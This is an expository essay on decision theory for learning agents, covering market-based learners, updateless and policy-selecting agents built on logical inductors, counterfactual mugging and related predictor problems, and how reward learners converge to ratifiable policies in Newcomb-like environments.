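Oesterheld suggested to Filan that, in a problem that never resets, hypotheses could forecast the discounted total of all later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 tomorrow counts as 0.9 today, and one the day after as 0.81. The winner of round 100 would then still be receiving tiny rewards in round 1,000. Oesterheld thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail, and noted that a hypothesis with a long plan must allow for the chance that a foolish hypothesis wins a round partway through. If a plan takes 50 rounds, earns a reward only when complete,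 and has a 1% chance of interruption in each round, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The hypothesis therefore has to lower its bid, which makes it harder to win the rounds it needs.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes another approach, a "deep market", in which bidders compete at each step for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects the reward for its action, then receives the next winner's bid. The design extends older learning programs such as the Hayek machine, which also sold the right to act at each step.

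In the driver's problem, if the morning's winner buys the pass, an afternoon bidder that has heard the traffic report can offer 1 on a clear day and 0.6 on a jammed one. These offers average 0.88, so after paying 0.15 for the pass, the morning's winner can afford to bid 0.73. A rival that does not buy the pass can afford only 0.60.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh regard the BRIA criterion as a precise form of the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect any information that traders could profit from. Their argument for the deep market concerns bidders' incentives once the market is in equilibrium, and does not establish that learning will bring the market there.

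*Economy of Minds* (2026), which also studies agents that bid for the right to act, shows how errors in bids add up over several steps. Suppose every bid is within β of the true long-run value of letting that bidder act. The best bidder's value is at most β above its bid, and the winner's value is at most β below its own, higher bid. The winner is therefore within 2β of the best. Over H steps with discount factor γ, the total loss is at most

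2β × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻¹)

With β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1.27, out of a possible total of 63.4 if no reward exceeds 1. The theorem assumes that bids are accurate. In the BRIA construction, the accounts penalise bids that are too high, but only for the reward of a single round.

None of these extensions makes an agent updateless. Suppose a BRIA repeatedly faces counterfactual mugging, and each round begins after the coin has landed. After tails, refusing always leaves it $100 better off in that round. Hypotheses that recommend refusing can therefore outbid those that recommend paying and still earn the reward they promise, so the agent learns to refuse. Passing bids backwards does not change this, because the $10,000 comes after heads and not at a later step after tails. If each round instead begins before the toss and the agent chooses between the two policies,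 it learns to pay, because paying averages $4,950 per round and refusing averages zero.

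## Can an agent fix its policy before it has finished thinking?

Omega can also run counterfactual mugging on a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for the $100 if the digit is 1 and rewarding a willingness to pay if it is 0. No event settles the digit, so the closest equivalent to the time before the toss is the time before the agent has calculated the digit. If the agent then assigns even odds to 0 and 1, a policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is 1, paying only costs it $100.

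To be updateless about a computation, an agent has to choose its policy before it knows the computation's result. But if it chooses too early, it has little idea what any policy would lead to.

### Why the agent cannot simply go back

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a hidden bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows b, but a predictor that is otherwise far more powerful does not. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if b were 0. With a reward of $100 and an accurate predictor, the payoffs are:

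| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the 5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the 10 if b = 0, the 5 if b = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that chooses after learning b always takes the 10, because if b is 1 it cannot change what it would have done if b were 0, and if b is 0 no reward is at stake. It therefore averages $10 when it could average $57.50. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem when deciding how to bet on a weak hand.

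An agent with an ordinary prior over b could go back to that prior and pick the best policy in the table, but an agent that learns about computations through a logical inductor has no such prior, because the logical induction criterion allows almost any prices on the first day.

Theorists tried using a "universal inductor", which receives no theorems and whose prices form a consistent probability distribution at every stage. The agent can then represent what it has learned by conditioning on it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains why this does not produce the right kind of ignorance. Once a sufficiently advanced universal inductor has conditioned on enough digits of pi, it gives a high probability to the true value of a much later digit. This happens because the inductor initially gives a positive probability to the sequence that matches pi exactly, and each further digit is evidence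 for that sequence. The agent can therefore be nearly certain of the later digit while still unsure which axioms hold.

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski instead judges a strategy by its average payoff over a sequence of problems. If Omega uses a new digit each time, always paying earns about $4,950 on average, and always refusing earns nothing. The agent keeps its current strategy unless another on a finite list would have averaged at least ε more. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best on the list if each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear. The proof also assumes that the agent can reliably work out what each strategy would have earned.

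The weakness is that the agent's decision depends on the choice of sequence. If the sequence contains only the digits that lead Omega to ask for money, paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses, even though each request is the same as before. The sequence works much like a prior, and the theory has no rule for choosing the right one.

### Letting early prices choose the policy

Later the same year, Demski proposed a method that doesn't require an average over past problems. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a program. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the chosen program determines how the agent uses the later prices.

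On day n, the agent can calculate the market's full list of prices, Pₙ. It first stops at an earlier day m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n, and chooses

best = the program p in Cₙ that maximises E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

It then takes the action best(Pₙ), the output of that program when given the day-n prices. The parts work as follows:

- Cₙ is a finite set of candidate policies. Each is a program that reads a list of prices and returns an action. One candidate might take whichever action has the highest expected value at the later prices, and another might always pay Omega.
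- E_m is the expected value calculated from the prices on day m.
- U(x) is the utility the agent gets from the problem it faces on day x. The formula uses an unspecified day x because a sentence that mentions n itself may be too long for the market to trade by day m.
- The condition f(x) = m limits x to days on which the agent consults the same early prices. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up, then the day-20 prices serve every day from 524,289 to 1,048,576.
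- The condition policy(x) = p treats the choice of a program as evidence about everything that depends on it, including predictions. This is evidential reasoning, applied to policies at an early stage of thought.

On rare days the agent explores by picking a program from Cₙ at random, much as in the earlier proposal for predictable exploration.

The set of candidates has to grow, or it might never include the best policy. But if it grows too fast, the early prices will be badly wrong for most candidates, and the program with the highest estimate will often be overvalued. Demski points out that if this error persisted, a trader could profit by betting against all the programs with the highest estimates. Slow enough growth should therefore remove the error, though Demski did not work out how slow it must be.

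The chosen program can be short even if the problem is hard, because it can leave most of the calculation to the later market. This also lets the agent use what it learns after day m, and the early prices determine only how it will respond to that information.

### The mathematical coin

Suppose the agent faces the pi version of counterfactual mugging on day 1,000,000, and the market's price for "the digit is 1" stays near 50 cents until about day 1,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy using the prices from day 20. At those prices, paying is worth $4,950, so the agent selects a program that pays, and the program still pays after later prices reflect that the digit is 1. If f(n) is n/2, the agent uses the prices from day 500,000, which already reflect the digit, so it refuses to pay.

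Demski argues that, in general, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early market to predict. The method should also handle the hidden bit if the early market cannot predict b, because the third policy in the table then has the highest expected value.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor runs a logical inductor only up to day g(n), which is earlier than day n. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the inductor's price for "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 cents. The agent can repeat the predictor's whole calculation, so it knows what is in the box before it chooses.

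This knowledge hurts an agent that chooses one action at a time. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains, so the agent takes both. The predictor comes to predict this, so the box stays empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A less capable agent that could not work out the contents might have taken one box and gotten $1 million.

An agent that selects a policy early can avoid this if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), because the predictor then has time to repeat the selection and see which program won. Under the early prices, the contents of the box are still uncertain and depend on the program, so a program that takes one box looks best. With a cut-off of 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box with a probability just above 0.95. The box is then always full, and the agent also collects the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, for an average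 of nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to its confidence, the agent loses about $10,000 and gains $10 for each percentage point of probability it gives to taking both boxes, so it always takes one.

Demski applies the same reasoning to an agent whose creator will run it only if it can be predicted to plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If the early prices leave open whether the creator ran the agent, it selects a program that plants them. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor some facts about the agent, or the agent's sense data, from the beginning. The early prices would then imply that the agent exists, and planting flowers would look like a pure loss.

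### XOR blackmail

In this problem, a predictor knows whether a rare disaster has struck and how the agent would respond to a letter demanding money. It sends the letter if either the disaster has struck or the agent would pay, but not both. The agent knows this rule. Suppose the disaster has a 1% probability and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000.

| Policy | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Expected loss |
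|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter arrives, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, no loss | Letter arrives, agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An evidential agent that has just received the letter will pay. If it pays, it can infer that there was no disaster, and if it refuses, it can infer that there was one, so paying looks $999,000 better. But the policy of paying doesn't change the chance of disaster. It only makes the agent receive a letter and lose $1,000 in the 99% of cases where it would otherwise have lost nothing.

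For a logical inductor, the letter has to enter the market's list of established facts. Demski therefore imagines that the predictor runs a copy of the agent whose list contains the letter, whether or not the real agent ever receives one. Before any letter arrives, the early market can learn that disasters are equally common under both policies, so the agent selects the policy of refusing.

Demski argues for all these outcomes informally, without proving them. The arguments are plausible because exploration keeps testing whole policies, and a market that mispriced them forever would offer traders a profit. The outcome when two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma is a guess. In the Troll Bridge problem, the method appears to fail for any f that keeps growing.

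### How early is early enough?

The results all depend on f. Suppose, for illustration, that prices become a sensible guide to policies after 1,000 days of trading. Three choices of f give very different agents:

| f(n) | Prices that select the policy on day 1,000,000 | First day on which 1,000-day-old prices select the policy |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | Day 20 | A number with 301 digits |
| √n | Day 1,000 | About day 1,000,000 |
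| n/2 | Day 500,000 | About day 2,000 |

With the logarithm, the agent would choose its policies badly for longer than any real agent will exist. With n/2, it would start choosing sensibly within a few years, but it would refuse to pay on any digit that the market can settle in half the available time. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful bounds on how long prices take to become reasonable, so the 1,000 days could be any number.

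Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that pays on easier mathematical coins has to take seriously more possibilities that a little thought would rule out. Demski's post calls the method a "dirty hack" and faults it for giving no guidance on where to stop. In a comment, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. Not all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore, so the agent selects a way of responding to information.

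Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage. The agent would use day f(f(n)) prices to decide how to use day f(n) prices, which would in turn determine how it uses day n prices. If f is a logarithm, day 5 prices would determine how the agent uses day 20 prices. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because an agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings that we do not think exist, while one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate.

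Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the problem, agreed in the same discussion that extra stages can help in particular cases. They give more protection against harmful knowledge, but the agent has to make its first selection using even cruder beliefs. Soto argues that no general rule can escape the dilemma, because the two dangers are by definition learning too little and learning too much. To avoid both, an agent would have to know already which facts it should learn. It could know this only if it happened to start with the right beliefs or thought for a long time, which would mean learning the facts. It also can't learn everything and then decide what to disregard, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

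This is a strong argument against a rule that works for every prior and every environment. It does not rule out an f that works well in the situations an agent is likely to meet, and Soto accepts that some choices may be better than others in practice.

### Ignoring only what the predictor ignores

The right amount of ignorance also depends on the predictor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. Every possible bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands on the losing side and may pay $100 if it lands on the winning side.

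Suppose Omega pays the $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 after seeing the same demonstration. The agent should then use the demonstration to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of losing is below 10/11, or about 0.909. It should pay after eight losing tosses out of eight, when the estimated chance of losing is 0.9, but refuse after ten out of ten, when the estimate is about 0.917. Suppose instead that Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of giving up the $10, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of what the demonstration shows. An updateless agent therefore uses the demonstration to estimate the bias exactly when Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing that same demonstration.

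*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a similar example. In its version of the mugging, the agent wins $2 if a bit is 1, provided that it would give up $1 if the bit were 0. Always being willing to pay is worth 50 cents on average. A second bit matches the first 75% of the time. If Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it asks what the agent would have done, the agent can look at that bit and be willing to pay only if it is 1. This policy is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents. The post proves, for ordinary probabilities, that an agent never loses by learning a fact that the predictor holds fixed, so it should learn all such facts before it selects a policy.

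This would be useful guidance if one could say which mathematical facts stay fixed when Omega imagines a different digit of pi. That question probably has no good answer, according to the post. A logical inductor contains traders that calculate pi using familiar formulas, random sampling, encrypted programs and methods nobody has invented yet. To imagine a different digit consistently, Omega would have to alter all these calculations, everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

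If Omega alters only the calculations it recognises, it may treat two agents differently because of how they think. Suppose the true digit is the one on which Omega gives money. In the imagined case, an agent whose traders use obscure methods still expects the true digit, so a policy of paying looks nearly free. It would pay, and Omega rewards it. A second agent, whose methods Omega knows how to alter, expects to lose in the imagined case, so it refuses and gets nothing. The post concludes that such muggings are unfair tests, and that they have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds.

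This is a good objection to the mathematical coin. It is weaker against Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor only estimates what the agent will actually do and does not have to imagine false mathematics.

### Can an updateless agent learn?

Demski returned to the method in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), arguing that thinking longer is a kind of updating. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should not update, so the theory cannot easily specify how long the agent should think. The agent could select the policy of waiting until it knows more, but only if its early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are, and no theorem about logical inductors guarantees this. Ideally, early beliefs would cover every result that later calculation might produce, so that a policy chosen early would respond sensibly to each, but Demski knew of nothing that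 achieved this.

By then, Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about the outside world, but no longer thought that this made sense for mathematics. In the post, Demski is somewhat uncomfortable with this split because the two kinds of uncertainty do not seem cleanly separate. Demski also argues that agents which all try to commit first end up racing to decide with the least information.

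In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski questions whether agents should be fully updateless even about ordinary coins. Suppose Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent uses its prior odds for the toss each time, so it pays $100 a week forever for the sake of an outcome it long ago learned did not happen. Many people who would pay once feel foolish by the hundredth week, and Demski expects them to feel even more foolish if the "coin" is a digit of pi.

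Another example in the post shows how a single odd hypothesis can determine an agent's policy. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent in fact lives on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is $1,000,000, a policy of refusing to pay Omega is worth $500,000 under the prior, and a policy of paying is worth only 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. The agent therefore refuses, no matter how clear it becomes that it is not in Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior contains many hypotheses like this one.

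A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that bad priors harm ordinary Bayesian agents too. An agent convinced that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat one. They do, but the example works only because nothing the agent sees in its lifetime counts against the belief. An ordinary agent stops giving weight to the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth, while an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight.

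Demski's remedy, eventual learning, is to choose at each time t the policy that looks best given the agent's beliefs at some earlier time, which must also advance without limit. The agent then eventually stops paying on the old toss but can still pay on new ones. The lag between the two times serves the same purpose as f, extended from mathematics to observations, and the proposal likewise does not specify its length. Demski also suggests treating the prior as a bargain between hypotheses, where a hypothesis that agreed to give up $100 once might not agree to do so every week forever. The post presents this as a rough idea.

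Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent that has failed to think of some possibility. In their example, Alice plays Chicken, a game in which each of two drivers can swerve or keep going, against an opponent who can predict her. If she is sure to keep going, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve, the opponent keeps going and she gets −1. She therefore commits to keep going, but she has not considered that the opponent might be crazy and never swerve, in which case they crash and she gets −10.

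When the opponent does not swerve, Alice realizes that the opponent might be crazy. A "closed-minded" Alice sticks to her commitment, while an "open-minded" Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy opponents, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If that prior gives crazy opponents a probability of 0.5, going straight is worth −5 and being ready to swerve is worth −1, so she swerves. She does the same for any probability above 0.1.

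This is still updateless, because seeing the oncoming car makes her think of the hypothesis but doesn't count as evidence for it. However, a normal opponent who foresees her reaction can keep going just to make her think of it, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from such tricks, and they prefer the best policy. When a commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value whenever it can revoke a commitment, Macé and colleagues replied that it loses nothing when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

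They leave logical uncertainty aside, so their proposal does not determine f. One of them notes in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the original idea allowed an agent to revise its prior when it thought of new possibilities or found better principles for setting priors. Demski's eventual learning goes further because it makes the agent eventually take in every fact. *Coherent Care* also defends updateless choice against theories on which agents always update, but it allows some updating.

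### Would the agent want to replace its policy?

One argument for updateless choice is that an agent that chooses each action separately would often want to rewrite itself. In the hidden-bit problem, it would commit to taking the 5 when b is 0 if it could do so before learning b. Ideally, an agent that selects its policy early would not want to rewrite itself.

Demski gives an informal reason to expect that an agent won't need to rewrite itself when the early prices select one policy for a whole series of decisions. If the policy would do better to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, it could instead look up the later market's beliefs about what that other policy would do, and do the same. Demski thinks this argument could probably be turned into a theorem, but is not satisfied with it, because the agent has still locked in its policy, which may or may not be clever enough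 to look for improvements. An agent that kept thinking about which policy to follow and still never wanted to rewrite itself would be more convincing, but Demski doubts that this approach can produce one.

Macé and colleagues list three reasons an open-minded agent may have to become closed-minded: open-mindedness may take more computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and others may treat a closed-minded agent differently. For instance, others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which can make it a more effective commitment.

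In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that any updateless agent would not rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* sketches several. The simplest assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once and that its utility depends only on its outward behavior. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy then produces the same behavior without the rewriting. Both have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles every response in advance with one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

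They also study an agent that works out its response to each observation separately, though still from its prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red in the other round, the expected value of red is $4.50 and that of green is $1, so it presses red. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses whole policies.

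Demski and colleagues prove that, under several further assumptions, this agent also has no reason to rewrite itself if such failures do not arise. It does not have to know what it will do later, only that it will use the same decision rule. But its estimate of how well that rule will do must be at least as high as it would be if it already knew the action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also allows each rewrite to change only one response, and it requires the agent to have beliefs about its own expectations that no feasible method provides.

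For an agent that is uncertain about computations, there is only a conjecture. One obstacle is that such an agent learns by thinking as well as by observing, so its policy has to respond to its entire belief state. To weigh the possible belief states, the early market would need prices for sentences that describe complete price lists. But a sentence that lists every current price is much longer than any sentence currently traded on the market.

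Sam Eisenstat proposed to fill this gap with "Bayesian logical induction", which adds probabilities for these very long sentences. Today's price of a claim must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each price list:

P(claim today) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × (price of the claim in Q)

For example, a bet on a digit of pi may be priced at 50 cents today because tomorrow's list is equally likely to price it at $1 or at nothing. Each day's change in prices is then an ordinary Bayesian update on which list appeared. An agent could treat the lists as observations and choose a policy for responding to them, much as it would for a coin toss.

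The equation alone does not make those probabilities sensible. A market also satisfies it by assigning probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. An agent with these beliefs would give no weight to the possibility of learning the digit, so it would have no reason to plan for it. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would help, such as requiring general beliefs to be applied to each particular case even when the resulting sentence is very long. They have not yet shown that any set of conditions makes an early market's beliefs good enough for choosing a policy.

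## What do reward learners settle on when the environment responds to their policy?

To choose a policy early, an agent needs beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Most learning programs have no such beliefs. They estimate the reward each action brings, update the estimates from experience, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. This works well when rewards depend only on what the agent does, but it can go wrong when others know how the agent tends to behave.

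In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving will probably do better, because the car avoids accidents and loses little time. But once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. Journeys then get longer and some of the safety benefit disappears, which the experiment couldn't show because it only tested careful driving when nobody expected it.

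### Newcomb-like decision processes

The standard model of learning from rewards is the Markov decision process. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the chance of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomb-like decision process, both may also depend on the agent's policy, which here gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action under a policy is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy, in an environment that responds to that policy.

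Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The transparent box holds 5. A predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box, and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are:

- Taking one box: 10p
- Taking both boxes: 5 + 10p
- Following the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But whatever the probability p of taking one box, taking both looks better by 5. A learner that starts at p = 1/2 finds that taking one box earns 5 and taking both earns 10, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the learner's estimates for both choices fall, but they still differ by 5. If the learner's policy converges, it ends at p = 0 and earns 5.

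This predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice. If it could predict the choice itself with a fixed accuracy, rewards would depend only on the action, and the learner would learn that taking one box gives a higher reward. Whether a BRIA takes one box also depends on what the predictor can foresee.

### Ratifiable policies

Some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are the best ones given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and each action as an act. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value available under that policy. A policy is weakly ratifiable if the actions it takes all have the same value, even if other actions have a higher one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable.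 Every policy that never randomises is weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box.

They prove that if a learner meets two conditions, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. In the limit, it must almost always take an action with the highest estimate, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. If the limiting policy kept taking an inferior action, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would stop taking it. In a continuous process, common learning methods meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often and adjust their estimates at suitable rates. A learner whose estimates are accurate only for actions it keeps taking can converge to any weakly ratifiable policy, so it could settle on taking one box by luck.

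A process is continuous if a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous process has a strongly ratifiable policy, using the same fixed-point theorem that establishes the existence of reflective oracles. They argue that continuity is often realistic, because even someone who has the agent's code may be able to estimate its probabilities only by running it repeatedly, and the results vary smoothly with the policy.

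A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. If surviving is worth 10 and the traveller stays with probability d, Damascus is worth 10 × (1 − d) and Aleppo is worth 10d, so the only ratifiable policy is d = 1/2. A traveller who never randomises always dies, while this policy is worth 5, which is the most any policy can achieve.

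Other problems have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose the learner plays a coordination game with someone who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. If x is the probability of choosing a, then a is worth 2x and b is worth 1 − x. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, which is worth 2; always choosing b, which is worth 1; and choosing a with probability 1/3, which is worth 2/3. A learner that starts with x below 1/3 gets more reward from b, so it tends to end up always choosing b and getting a reward of 1.

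The loss can be much larger. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. The second action gives a reward of −100 × (x − 1/2)², and the first gives 1 more. The best policy is x = 0.505, with an expected reward of about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take the first action, which has an expected reward of −24.

### When learning never settles

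A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action with the highest estimate but explores with a small probability ε. It cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because it never mixes evenly. Death usually finds the learner in the city it favours, so its estimate for that city falls and it switches to the other. It may spend half its days in each city and still do badly, because Death responds to each day's policy. With ε = 0.01, it averages 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10 = 0.198 a day, whereas an even mix would average 5.

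A "softmax" learner can mix, because its probability of taking an action rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. The learner gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which an agent still gets 5 if Death finds it in Aleppo. The best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which earns about 6.67 on average. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds at each of many cooling speeds, and the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

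Lowering the temperature slowly does not always help. Bell and colleagues describe the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and in which only an even mix is ratifiable. Close to that mix, however, an action's reward rises with the probability of taking it, so a learner that slightly favours one action finds that action more rewarding and drifts further from the mix. They prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges on this problem.

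They also simulated a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner kept changing its favourite move, and the periods between changes grew longer. So even the overall frequencies of the moves seem never to settle, although Bell and colleagues could not prove this.

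Failing to converge can leave the learner better off. In this game, always playing rock draws every time and is worth 0, but it is not ratifiable because paper would win. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix, worth (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. A learner that doesn't converge loses only about 0.09 a game, because on most rounds both players make the move it currently favours.

### Regret and private randomness

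Theorists often judge a learner by its regret. The usual measure, external regret, compares the learner's reward with what it would have received by taking a single action in every round, if the environment had still behaved the same way. They usually want the average regret per round to shrink to zero.

As in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a learner cannot always achieve this without private randomness, which is random numbers that the environment cannot predict. If Death can predict the traveller's choice each day, the traveller always dies. The city the traveller chose less often would have been safe on at least half of the days, so the traveller's average regret is at least 5 however it learns.

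Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents nearly always have private randomness in practice. To predict one exactly, an opponent would need its source code, the state of its machine and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. They are still reluctant to base a theory of rational choice on this assumption, since an agent could lack it.

Their other objection applies even when the agent can randomise. In their variant of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

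1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

Always taking the second option, with the environment's response unchanged, would pay 1/4 + p/2 + p/4. The regret is the difference, p²/4.

| p | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p, so an agent that minimises regret also minimises its reward. If the second option gave the same reward as the first, every policy would have zero regret, although the reward would still range from 0.25 to 0.75 across policies. The BRIA standard avoids this problem because it compares promises only with rewards the agent receives.

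### Policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's results with an impossible situation, in which the learner makes different choices but the environment still responds to the original ones. A learner could even keep its regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad", which means finding an action that ruins the rewards of every alternative.

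They propose measuring policy regret instead. If u(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ, the two measures are

external regret = max over y of Σ [u(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − u(a₁, …, aₜ)]

policy regret = max over y of Σ [u(y, …, y) − u(a₁, …, aₜ)]

where each sum runs over all rounds. In policy regret, the environment responds to the alternative as if the learner had followed it from the start.

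Suppose Newcomb's predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, with the same 5 and 10 in the boxes. If the agent takes one box in a fraction x of the rounds, it averages 5 + 5x. Taking both boxes every time would have averaged 5 + 10x if the predictions had stayed the same, so the average external regret is 5x. Taking one box every time would have averaged 10 with the predictor responding to those choices, so the average policy regret is 5 × (1 − x). The two regrets always add up to 5, so the agent cannot make both small. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that such conflicts exist in general. They also show that both regrets can vanish together in a game between two players who each keep external regret low and whose choices are not very sensitive to the opponent's recent moves.

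No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. With two actions, a learner must take at least one of them in the first round with probability 1/2 or more. An environment could give no reward in any later round if the learner starts with that action, and the maximum reward in every later round if it starts with the other. The learner then loses at least half of the possible reward on average. Its external regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round affects its reward.

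If the environment responds only to a limited number of recent rounds, the learner can hold each action for a whole batch of rounds and learn from the average reward. In the example with the repeating predictor, a batch of 100 rounds averages at least 9.9 if the learner takes one box and at most 5.1 if it takes both, so it learns to take one box. The batches must be longer than the number of rounds the environment responds to, and learning is slower because each batch counts as a single trial. An algorithm whose external regret after T rounds grows like T^(1/2) has a batched version whose policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the batched version's policy regret after a million rounds is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, compared with an external regret of 1,000 for the original algorithm.

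### Should a rational agent's policy be ratifiable?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's policy should be ratifiable. One argument in favour is that an agent whose policy is not ratifiable knowingly takes an inferior action. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already responded to the agent's policy by the time the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. A ratifiable policy gives the agent no such reason to depart from it. Requiring ratifiability also gives the right answer in Death in Damascus. An agent can check whether its policy is ratifiable by looking only at the environment it is in, without knowing how that environment would respond to policies it has never tried.

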